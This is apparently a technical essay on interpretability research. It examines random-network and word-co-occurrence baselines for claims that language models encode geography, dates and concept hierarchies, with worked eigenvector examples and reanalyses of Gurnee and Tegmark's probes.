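Z measures the gap in R² relative to the spread of scores among random networks, so a Z of 25 doesn't mean that the gap is large. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, a gap of 0.1 would be enough to produce it. The spread may be tiny when the random networks all share one embedding table. Z also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of places.

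Another problem is that the random blocks degrade the embeddings they receive. A trained network whose blocks passed the embeddings along unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and beat the random networks' 0.38 without computing anything about geography. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. To support this, the final layers have to beat 0.45, which the large Z against the random blocks can't establish by itself.

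### Causal tests can succeed on random networks too

Researchers might hope to avoid these problems by intervening on the network instead of probing it. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm that the network might be using and check whether interventions on the two have matching effects. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then continues "Kristi gave a mango to", so the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If we replace its value with the value from a sentence whose giver was named first, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi". If the network uses this algorithm, copying the matching part of its activation should change its answer too.

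To find that part, researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activation h in new coordinates. They then

1. compute φ(h) for the original sentence and for the other sentence,
2. replace a chosen group of coordinates in the original with those of the other,
3. apply φ⁻¹ to get an ordinary activation, and
4. let the network finish its computation.

The score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers train φ to raise this score, so φ, like a probe, can learn the task itself.

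Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
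- the network solves the task.

A sufficiently complicated φ can treat each activation as an entry in a lookup table and arrange the table so that every swap produces an activation with the desired output. A perfect score is then no evidence of how the network works.

The last assumption means the theorem doesn't apply to random networks, but the experiments cover them. With a neural network as the alignment map, the score on the giving task reached 100 percent for randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The score exceeded 80 percent on a small random network whose task was to compare two pairs of objects. But even the flexible maps stayed near 50 percent for an algorithm that copies the first object, apparently because the maps were still too small.

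The usual reply is to restrict the map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. For the task with pairs of objects, they say, rotating the activations is enough to reveal the algorithm in a trained network. They knew of no pretrained language model that stores such a variable in a form that requires a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues' own results partly support this reply. Pythia-410M began to learn the giving task around training step 3,000, and a linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that they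 have no formal reason for preferring linear maps.

Restricting the map seems to restore much of the test's meaning, but it isn't sufficient. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. On Pythia-1B, this made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, as if English had "the man is" but "the woman are". One direction in the activation separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another shifts the verb. The map connected the two, although the model does not. The researchers found a similar connection in Llama-3.1-8B for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.

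Researchers can also test a learned map or probe by holding out whole names or words instead of individual sentences. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with the giving task, the map failed on names absent from its training sentences, as a probe that memorises words would. Running the restricted search on random networks as well shows how much of the score the map can produce when the network is untrained.

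### What training adds includes co-occurrence

Even a finding that passes all these comparisons shows only that training mattered. Random weights contain no trace of the training text, so a network that had learned only which words occur together would also score higher than a random one. For example, the R² of 0.45 from Pythia-160m's embeddings is clearly a product of training, but an embedding table holds one fixed vector per token, and fixed vectors learned from co-occurrence might score as high. Keeping the trained embeddings in the null network controls for their contribution, but not for the associations that the blocks above them have learned for whole names and phrases.

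Partly trained checkpoints come closer than random-weight networks to the null we need, because their weights reflect the training text. Early in training, a language model may rely mainly on word frequency. Sutter and colleagues tentatively explain a dip in one of their scores for Pythia-410M at step 1,000 this way. A somewhat later checkpoint might approximate a model of simple word associations, but the researcher can't choose which associations it has learned or be sure that it has learned nothing else. Testing the co-occurrence null properly requires working out what co-occurrence would produce by itself.

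## How word co-occurrence produces circles, maps and hierarchies

Co-occurrence is the simplest kind of word association, and mathematics can predict much of the geometry it produces. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would if they were independent:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P(i) is the probability of word i. If *ski* and *December* co-occur twice as often as they would if they were independent, their PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. Independent words have a PMI of 0, and words that never co-occur have a PMI of minus infinity.

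### From counts to vectors

Word2vec is a popular method for learning static word vectors without computing PMI. It learns two vectors for each word, w for the word itself and c for its role as a neighbour of other words. It is trained to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from fake pairs with a randomly drawn neighbour, and it estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)).

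Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best for this task. Suppose there are N real pairs and k fake pairs for each real one. A given pair then turns up N P(w, c) times as a real pair and, on average, k N P(w) P(c) times as a fake one. The estimate is best when its odds equal the ratio of these two numbers, so

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

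Word2vec therefore implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant: it looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the table.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to vary independently. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has more than 300 million pairs, and vectors of a few hundred numbers are too short to fit a separate value for each pair. Levy and Goldberg note that word2vec then allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones, but their result doesn't determine which approximation it learns.

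Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They gave each word a single vector, replaced the training objective with a polynomial that approximates it for small dot products, and weighted the pairs so that an error on any pair costs the same. Training then minimises the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² over all pairs, where M is a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

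Mᵢⱼ = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

M is close to PMI for most pairs but stays between −2 and 2. If two words co-occur 22 percent more often than they would if they were independent, both measures are about 0.20. If they co-occur three times as often, M is 1 and PMI is 1.10. If they never co-occur, M is −2.

The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern v, with one number per word, that M merely rescales: Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If we scale each pattern to length 1, the best vector of d numbers for word i is

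wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

where λ₁ to λ_d are the d largest eigenvalues. (They have to be positive, which is easily true in practice.) Training picks up the patterns one at a time, starting with the largest. On Wikipedia, each of the top patterns corresponds to a recognisable topic.

The solution depends on the equal weighting, and nobody knows which approximation training finds for arbitrary weights. But the simplified models learned features very similar to word2vec's and scored about the same on standard tests. We can therefore make the co-occurrence null precise by counting the pairs, computing the top eigenvectors, and checking whether they already have the geometry we are testing for.

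### Four seasons on a circle

Suppose that M depends only on how far apart two words are in the year. Here is a made-up example for the names of the seasons:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

In these numbers, neighbouring seasons co-occur 22 percent more often than independent words would, and opposite seasons a third less often. The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

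The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Multiplying M by a pattern replaces each season's value with a weighted sum of the values at fixed distances from it. If the pattern is a wave, this adds up shifted copies of the wave, which gives another wave of the same frequency. The weights are the same in both directions around the year, so the shifts cancel and only the height of the wave changes. For example, take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), a cosine that peaks in winter. Its new value for winter is 1 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 1.4, and its new value for spring is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0. The full set is:

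| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Before plotting vectors, researchers usually centre them by subtracting their average, which removes the constant pattern. The two largest remaining components are the cosine and sine patterns. After scaling, they put winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The alternating pattern adds a third dimension, in which winter and summer sit 0.22 above the plane and spring and autumn sit 0.22 below it, so the circle bends into a saddle.

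With a first row of (a, b, c, b), the circle has eigenvalue a − c and the alternating pattern has eigenvalue a − 2b + c. Whatever the exact numbers, the circle has the larger eigenvalue if b is greater than c, meaning that neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend this argument to months, years and places. They assume that how much more often two such words co-occur than they would by chance depends only on how far apart the times or places they name are. They call this assumption translation symmetry.

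They also explain why text might have this symmetry. Imagine that every passage has a time of year t, and that each word i is most common around its own time tᵢ:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, then averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) g(u + Δ) over the year. Suppose the frequency of each word swings by 60 percent either way, as a cosine. Then K(Δ) = 0.18 cos Δ, so two words with the same season co-occur 18 percent more often than independent words, and two words from opposite seasons 18 percent less often. Many words besides the months are seasonal, such as *ski* and *beach*, and for that reason the circle of months survives even without the counts of months co-occurring with each other.

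On this account, the circle comes from word counts, but the word counts have their shape because of the actual year.

### Curves for years and maps for places

Years have a beginning and an end, so their matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues found that for both months and years, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the gap in time. They rescaled the range of years to run from −1 to 1 and solved the case where M is e^(−distance/σ), with σ setting how quickly co-occurrence falls. The patterns are again waves, with sizes

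aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)]

The ends of the range determine the allowed frequencies kₙ, which are no longer whole multiples of a single frequency. For σ = 1, the first four frequencies are about 2.03, 3.29, 4.91 and 6.36, and the squared sizes of their components are about 0.39, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.05. The largest component mostly rises from early years to late ones, and the next is high in the middle of the range and low at both ends. Plotting these two against each other gives a horseshoe. Further components add faster and smaller waves, which accounts for the "ripples" that researchers had found in language models' representations of years and other sequences.

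No single component is a timeline, because even the slowest wave reverses direction shortly before each end of the range. But a linear probe can add waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. For a coordinate that wraps around, the nth wave accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance, so a probe reaches an R² of 0.61 with one wave, 0.76 with two and 0.94 with ten.

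In D dimensions, the unexplained share of the variance falls as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components the probe can use. Halving that share takes about twice as many components on a line but four times as many on a map, because a map needs waves in every direction. By Karkada and colleagues' formula, an R² of 0.94 takes 21 components in one dimension and about 360 in two.

The proof covers only coordinates that wrap around, and it describes how well the best probe can fit the items it was trained on, not held-out items. Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 of them. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. The held-out error peaked sharply at 60 components, where the probe had as many weights as training items. Penalising large weights removed this peak.

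We should therefore expect a probe to recover coordinates from any vectors built on co-occurrence that falls with distance. Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that places have linearly decodable coordinates doesn't by itself count against the co-occurrence null, though the probe's accuracy could.

For real places, the waves are only approximate because places aren't evenly spaced. Karkada and colleagues took the 48 contiguous US states, assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between state centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues vary slowly across the map, and those with smaller eigenvalues vary faster, as the theory for evenly spaced places suggests.

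### How well the predictions match

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, counting pairs of words up to 16 words apart. They estimated σ from these counts rather than fitting it to the vectors, so the theory predicted the vectors' shape. They computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training word2vec, so the comparison tests the symmetry assumption but not the account of training, which rests on the 2025 work.

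The months formed the predicted circle. The 365 dates of the year also traced the predicted curves when each date, such as "January 1", was a single word in the vocabulary. Years formed an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that the co-occurrence of years around them no longer depends only on the gap between the years.

The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but it usually got the overall size of the components wrong. The simple version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas in Wikipedia about half are negative.

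Karkada and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, with prompts like "The month of the year is January". Its activations for months also lay on a circle, and those for years on a rippled curve. But years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations because Gemma processes a year one digit at a time. For the states, they left out the largest component of Gemma's activations, which mainly picked out two-token names like New York and West Virginia. The next components resembled the predicted maps, though less closely than word vectors with few dimensions did.

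These comparisons are side-by-side plots with no overall score. They are good evidence that the broad shapes are the same, but they don't show how much of a language model's geometry is explained by co-occurrence.

A matching shape would not show that co-occurrence produced it. The derivation of the circle assumes only that the similarity between months depends on how far apart they are in the year, whatever the source of that similarity. A network that learned the order of the months some other way, and gave nearby months similar activations, would have the same circle. The theory therefore means that the circle is not evidence against the co-occurrence null, but it doesn't confirm the null either. Irregularities would be better evidence. For example, kinks at the world wars in a language model's representation of years would point to co-occurrence, because there is no reason for a plain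 timeline to bend there.

### Analogies

Word vectors are best known for analogies such as *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derive this from words with yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, coded as +1 or −1. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by its own factor, regardless of their other attributes. PMI is a logarithm, so it turns this product into a sum with separate terms for each attribute.

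Suppose two words co-occur 1.5 times as often if they agree on royalty and 0.5 times as often if they differ, and that the factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pair, this gives

PMI(i, j) = 0.55 × royalᵢ × royalⱼ + 0.20 × maleᵢ × maleⱼ

Two-dimensional vectors reproduce this table. *King* is at (0.74, 0.45), *man* at (−0.74, 0.45) and *woman* at (−0.74, −0.45). Then *king* − *man* + *woman* = (0.74, −0.45), which is the vector for *queen*. The four words form a rectangle however strong each attribute is.

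Vectors fitted to the plain ratio P(i, j)/(P(i) P(j)), rather than to its logarithm, also pick up products of attributes, which make the analogies less accurate as the vectors gain dimensions. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, Korchinski and colleagues found that Wikipedia vectors built from the logarithm were more accurate than those built from the plain ratio, and stayed accurate at high dimensions. Real languages lack words for most combinations of attributes, but in simulations the analogies still worked with most of the possible words missing.

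Word co-occurrence may not explain why language models have linear directions for concepts, because the models don't learn from word pairs alone. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified form of next-token prediction in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the context and the next token. They prove that parallel directions arise if the odds of one concept don't depend on the others, much as in the analogy argument. But their simulations also produced such directions when the concepts had random dependencies on each other. They explain that a context often rules out one value of a concept, and learning to give the excluded tokens almost no probability pushes the difference vectors for that concept into the same direction. A linear direction could therefore come from the training method as well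 as from word counts.

### Hierarchies

The claim about hierarchies concerns unembedding vectors. A language model has one of these for every token, and it scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's vector with its final activation. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated a vector for each concept from the tokens that belong to it. In their account, the step from a general concept to a more specific one is at right angles to the general one:

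(bird − animal) · animal = 0

Park and colleagues argue that replacing a bird with a fish should change which animal a text is about, but not whether it is about an animal. They also argue that sets of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents). In the 2024 workshop version of their paper, they tested this on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes words into categories and subcategories.

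*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reran their code on concepts that should not have this geometry. Categories that each contained about a hundred unrelated things produced the same right angles and simplices. The animal categories also produced them when random numbers replaced the trained unembeddings. Joy and sadness were at right angles too, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

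Part of the cause is whitening, which rescales the unembeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and pushes tokens towards right angles with each other. The number of dimensions explains much of the rest. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two random vectors with that many dimensions is typically within about 1/√2048, or 0.02, of zero.

If the token vectors are at right angles, any invented hierarchy passes. Take tokens *a*, *b* and *c* with vectors of length 1, declare them "bleggs", as the post does, and let the vector for blegg be their average. Then

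blegg · (a − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The post uses the sum of the three vectors, for which this product isn't zero, but the average gives the result the argument requires. For any vectors, the differences between a category's members and their average add up to zero, so the products of those differences with the average also add up to zero. The objection seems right that these right angles shouldn't count as evidence that training arranged the concepts in a hierarchy.

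A different prediction does depend on the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words co-occur less the further apart they are along the WordNet tree. To see what follows, take four words, with M equal to 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 within plants or within animals, and 0.1 between a plant and an animal:

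| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.3 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The constant eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue, followed by the broadest division and then finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that the main divisions come in this order for any binary tree whose branches are all equally deep, as long as M is positive and decreases with distance.

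They then sampled many such trees of 15 words from WordNet. For each tree, they measured how much the space spanned by the top components of the real vectors overlapped with the space spanned by the predicted ones. Both Wikipedia word vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the predictions substantially better than when the words were shuffled, and the result was similar without whitening. The comparison with shuffled words shows that the predicted order is present, but not that co-occurrence accounts for most of the geometry.

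Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of right angles on vectors computed from their fitted co-occurrence curve alone. These vectors passed about as well as Gemma's did, although even in theory the angles are only close to 90 degrees. As a control, they gave each concept the wrong parent, which moved the result well away from zero. This control doesn't resolve the objection in the forum post, because random unembeddings would probably show the same gap. If *oak* has nothing in common with *vehicle*, then (oak − vehicle) · vehicle is negative simply because the vehicle vector is subtracted. The order of the divisions is better evidence, since random vectors would not be expected to separate plants from animals first.

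### Context and use

In the Wikipedia vectors, *May* lies off the circle of months because the same vector also represents the verb *may*. Karkada and colleagues left the word out when computing the components. Nava and Wyart likewise kept only words that had a single sense among their candidates.

Language models can use context to improve the position of an ambiguous word. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, *May* stayed out of place in every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before the name, *May* moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. The circle itself may come from word counts, but the network used the other words in the prompt to distinguish the month from other meanings of *may*. A theory with one fixed vector per word can't describe that step, and nobody has yet extended the theory to how transformers learn.

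The theory also does not show whether a model uses the geometry. Word2vec arranges the months in a circle without having to do any calculations with them, so finding the circle in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it. A circle would, however, help a model work out which month comes five months after November, and Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models do calculate with such structures.

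## Word vectors as a baseline for places and dates

Word vectors should contain some geographic information because they are learned from word co-occurrence. A researcher can measure how much by repeating a published probing study with word vectors in place of model activations.

### Gurnee and Tegmark's probes

Gurnee and Tegmark (ICLR 2024) presented their study as evidence in a wider dispute over whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something that reflects the real world. They concluded in favour of the second view and suggested that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model.

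They compiled six lists of names, ran each name through a model and recorded the activation at its last token. Their probe was a ridge regression, which chooses its weights to minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

The penalty λ discourages a probe with thousands of weights from fitting noise. These are the held-out R² values about 60 percent of the way through the layers:

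| List | Items | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

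At best, a nonlinear probe did only slightly better. The world places came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. About a quarter of the names included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing the state's own token, but the model still processes "Iowa" before the rest of the name.

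Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out to test whether the probes had only learned where each country's centre lies. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions lay closer to its true location than its own predicted position did, so 0.5 is chance and lower is better. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing country in roughly the right direction on the map but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography itself, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional labels could also explain it. Leaving out a century hardly changed the error for historical figures (0.115 to 0.119), though for most missing centuries the training set still included the centuries before and after.

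### Earlier maps from text

Researchers had extracted rough maps from text long before. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) computed word vectors from how often each word occurred in each paragraph of newspaper articles. They then measured the similarity between every two of 50 large US cities and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. Although this procedure uses no coordinates, positions on the plane correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61 and with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44, depending on the newspaper. For comparison, they asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a blank sheet, and the students' average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 and 0.83.

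The newspaper maps could equally well be upside down or mirrored, because similarities between cities don't determine a map's orientation. A probe learns the orientation from labels the researcher supplies, so part of the apparent map in a probing study comes from those labels, whatever vectors the probe is trained on.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared word vectors with language models directly. They trained probes to locate 3,527 cities and measured how much smaller the average error was than with shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, Word2Vec cut the error by 50 percent, GPT-2 by 36 percent and the larger BERT model by 56 percent. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec did best, at 67 percent. None of the probes was accurate, with typical errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed these weak results to the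 models' small size, which was a reasonable guess, but their own experiments had no word-vector baseline.

In *muddles about models*, a response to Gurnee and Tegmark, Gary Marcus objects that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. His objection does not establish how much of Llama-2's accuracy such sentences could explain.

### Running the baseline

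The baseline that Barenholtz ran on the places and historical figures has four steps:

1. Take the published names, targets and division into training and held-out items.
2. Replace each name's activation with the average of its words' static vectors.
3. Train the same kind of probe, choosing the penalty λ on training items only.
4. Score every representation with the same metric on the same held-out items, leaving out names that have no word vectors.

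Comparisons between word vectors and language models depend heavily on testing both on the same items. In an earlier version of the paper, Barenholtz used a hand-picked set of 100 cities around the world, and two sets of word vectors reached an R² between 0.66 and 0.87. The apparently small gap between these scores and Llama-2's published scores is unreliable, because well-known cities are easier than the obscure places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list, and 20 held-out cities are too few for a precise score.

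In the latest version (October 2026), averaged word vectors reach an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death on the published lists, depending on the set of vectors. Llama-2-7B reaches 0.88 and 0.78. Word vectors therefore recover a good deal of geography and history, but the language model clearly recovers more.

Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors are close to those of place names in one part of the world. The vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, and the vectors for places further west are closer to those for *ucla* and *purdue*. A probe can combine thousands of such weak cues, even though neither kind of word gives a location. Country names matter more than most vocabulary. Removing the 20 dimensions they mainly occupy lowers R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for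 comparable sets of other words, but most of the signal remains.

Most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from the layers above its embeddings. Vector length doesn't explain it, because when Barenholtz compressed Llama-2's activations to 300 numbers, the length of the word vectors, R² for coordinates fell only to about 0.87. Better embeddings for individual tokens don't explain it either. Averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over a name gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as ordinary word vectors and not far above the 0.45 that Pythia-160m's embeddings reached in the random-weight test.

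One thing those layers can do is work out which place a name refers to. An average of *San* and *José* mixes the associations of cities in California and Costa Rica with those of everything else called San or José. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia entry as well as for each word. The comparison covers the 89 percent of places and 63 percent of figures that have such an entity vector:

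| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

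The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. This can happen because R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent lower it as much as many moderate misses. Pythia apparently places most names fairly well and some very badly, while the entity vectors are less precise overall but make fewer very large errors. I would not treat the equal R² as a match in geographic knowledge.

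### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz next asked what the language models' extra accuracy consists of, using an oracle, a predictor that is given part of the answer. The country oracle looks up each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. Using no other information about the place, it reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2. An oracle that is given each figure's century reaches an R² that rounds to 1.00, because a century is short compared with the almost 3,000 years the list spans.

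In a related check, Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for all held-out places in the same country, which discards any ordering within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. For year of death, averaging within centuries raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94. Most of the variation in the predictions within a country or century is therefore error.

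Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting items into the right country or century, which is the kind of information that word associations carry. For R², this follows almost automatically, because only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in coordinates lies within countries. Any large gain in R² therefore has to come from placing countries better, even if a model encoded every location perfectly.

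Correlations within countries are more informative. After subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, Llama-2's predictions correlate with latitude at 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama-2 therefore captures the relative positions of places within a country only weakly, and GloVe hardly captures them at all. Within centuries, no representation in the full comparison has a correlation above 0.12, so there is little sign that any of them orders dates within a century.

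### Subtracting what word vectors predict

Barenholtz also tested whether probes on activations and probes on word vectors rely on the same information. The method, residualisation, removes from the activations whatever the word vectors can predict:

1. On the training items, fit a linear map B that predicts each activation a from the name's word vector s.
2. For every item, compute the prediction sB and subtract it, leaving the residual r = a − sB.
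3. Train a new probe on the residuals and score it on held-out items.
4. Repeat the removal with random directions that account for the same share of the activations' variance, and again with word vectors assigned to the wrong names.

The predictable part made up a third or less of the variance in the activations. Removing it lowered Llama-2's R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, and for year of death from 0.78 to about 0.3. Both controls left the scores almost unchanged, so the drop doesn't come from removing too much of the activation or from the fitting procedure.

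Residualisation can show that two representations share information, but not that they acquired it in the same way or that one contains nothing the other lacks. It therefore can't establish that most of Llama-2's geography is word association. Suppose a model's activations contained the exact latitude of every place, and the word vectors contained only its country. The best prediction of latitude from country is the country's average, and subtracting it would remove 96 percent of the variance in latitude. The new probe could then reach an R² of at most about 0.04, even though the original activations contained every latitude.

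Barenholtz recognised that country membership could account for the overlap and ran a further test. It first removes everything that a list of country labels can predict, and then also removes what the word vectors add beyond those labels. For Llama-2-7B the results are:

| What the new probe receives | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
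| Country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and word vectors removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

With country removed, R² falls sharply, but the ordering within countries improves considerably. These results are consistent because a correlation of 0.55 explains about 30 percent of the variance within countries, which is only 4 percent of the total variance, so it adds only about 0.01 to R². The original probe probably did worse within countries because its weights served mainly to place the countries correctly, since nearly all the squared error lies between countries.

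This table seems to be the best evidence in the study that Llama-2 does more than sort places coarsely. Removing the word vectors lowers the within-country correlations, so Llama-2 and the word vectors share some finer geography, but most of the ordering remains. The remaining ordering may still come from associations that averaged word vectors miss. A place's state or province is an obvious candidate, especially since a quarter of the names include one. The entity vectors evidently contain some of this information, with within-country correlations of 0.25 and 0.11.

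### Unfamiliar continents and periods

A random split gives the probe training examples from almost every country, so Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. For every representation, the probes did worse than simply predicting the average of the held-out coordinates. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors. With the Americas held out, the typical error in longitude was about 140 to 150 degrees for both word vectors and language models.

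These failures weaken the argument that success on held-out places reveals a map, but they are poor evidence that no map exists. A probe trained without American places has to predict longitudes outside its training range. If the model stores location along curves, as the theory of co-occurrence predicts, a linear fit to one part of the world may be badly wrong in another. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with single countries is easier, but word vectors might partly pass it too, because a missing country shares vocabulary with its neighbours.

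The representations differ more clearly on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and held out one period at a time. R² was −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors, but 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2. The difference is modest, and for figures who died before 1151 even Llama-2 was typically wrong by 509 years. Still, the entity vectors tied with Llama-2 on a random split but fell well behind it here, which suggests that the two arrange time differently.

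### Objections to the comparison

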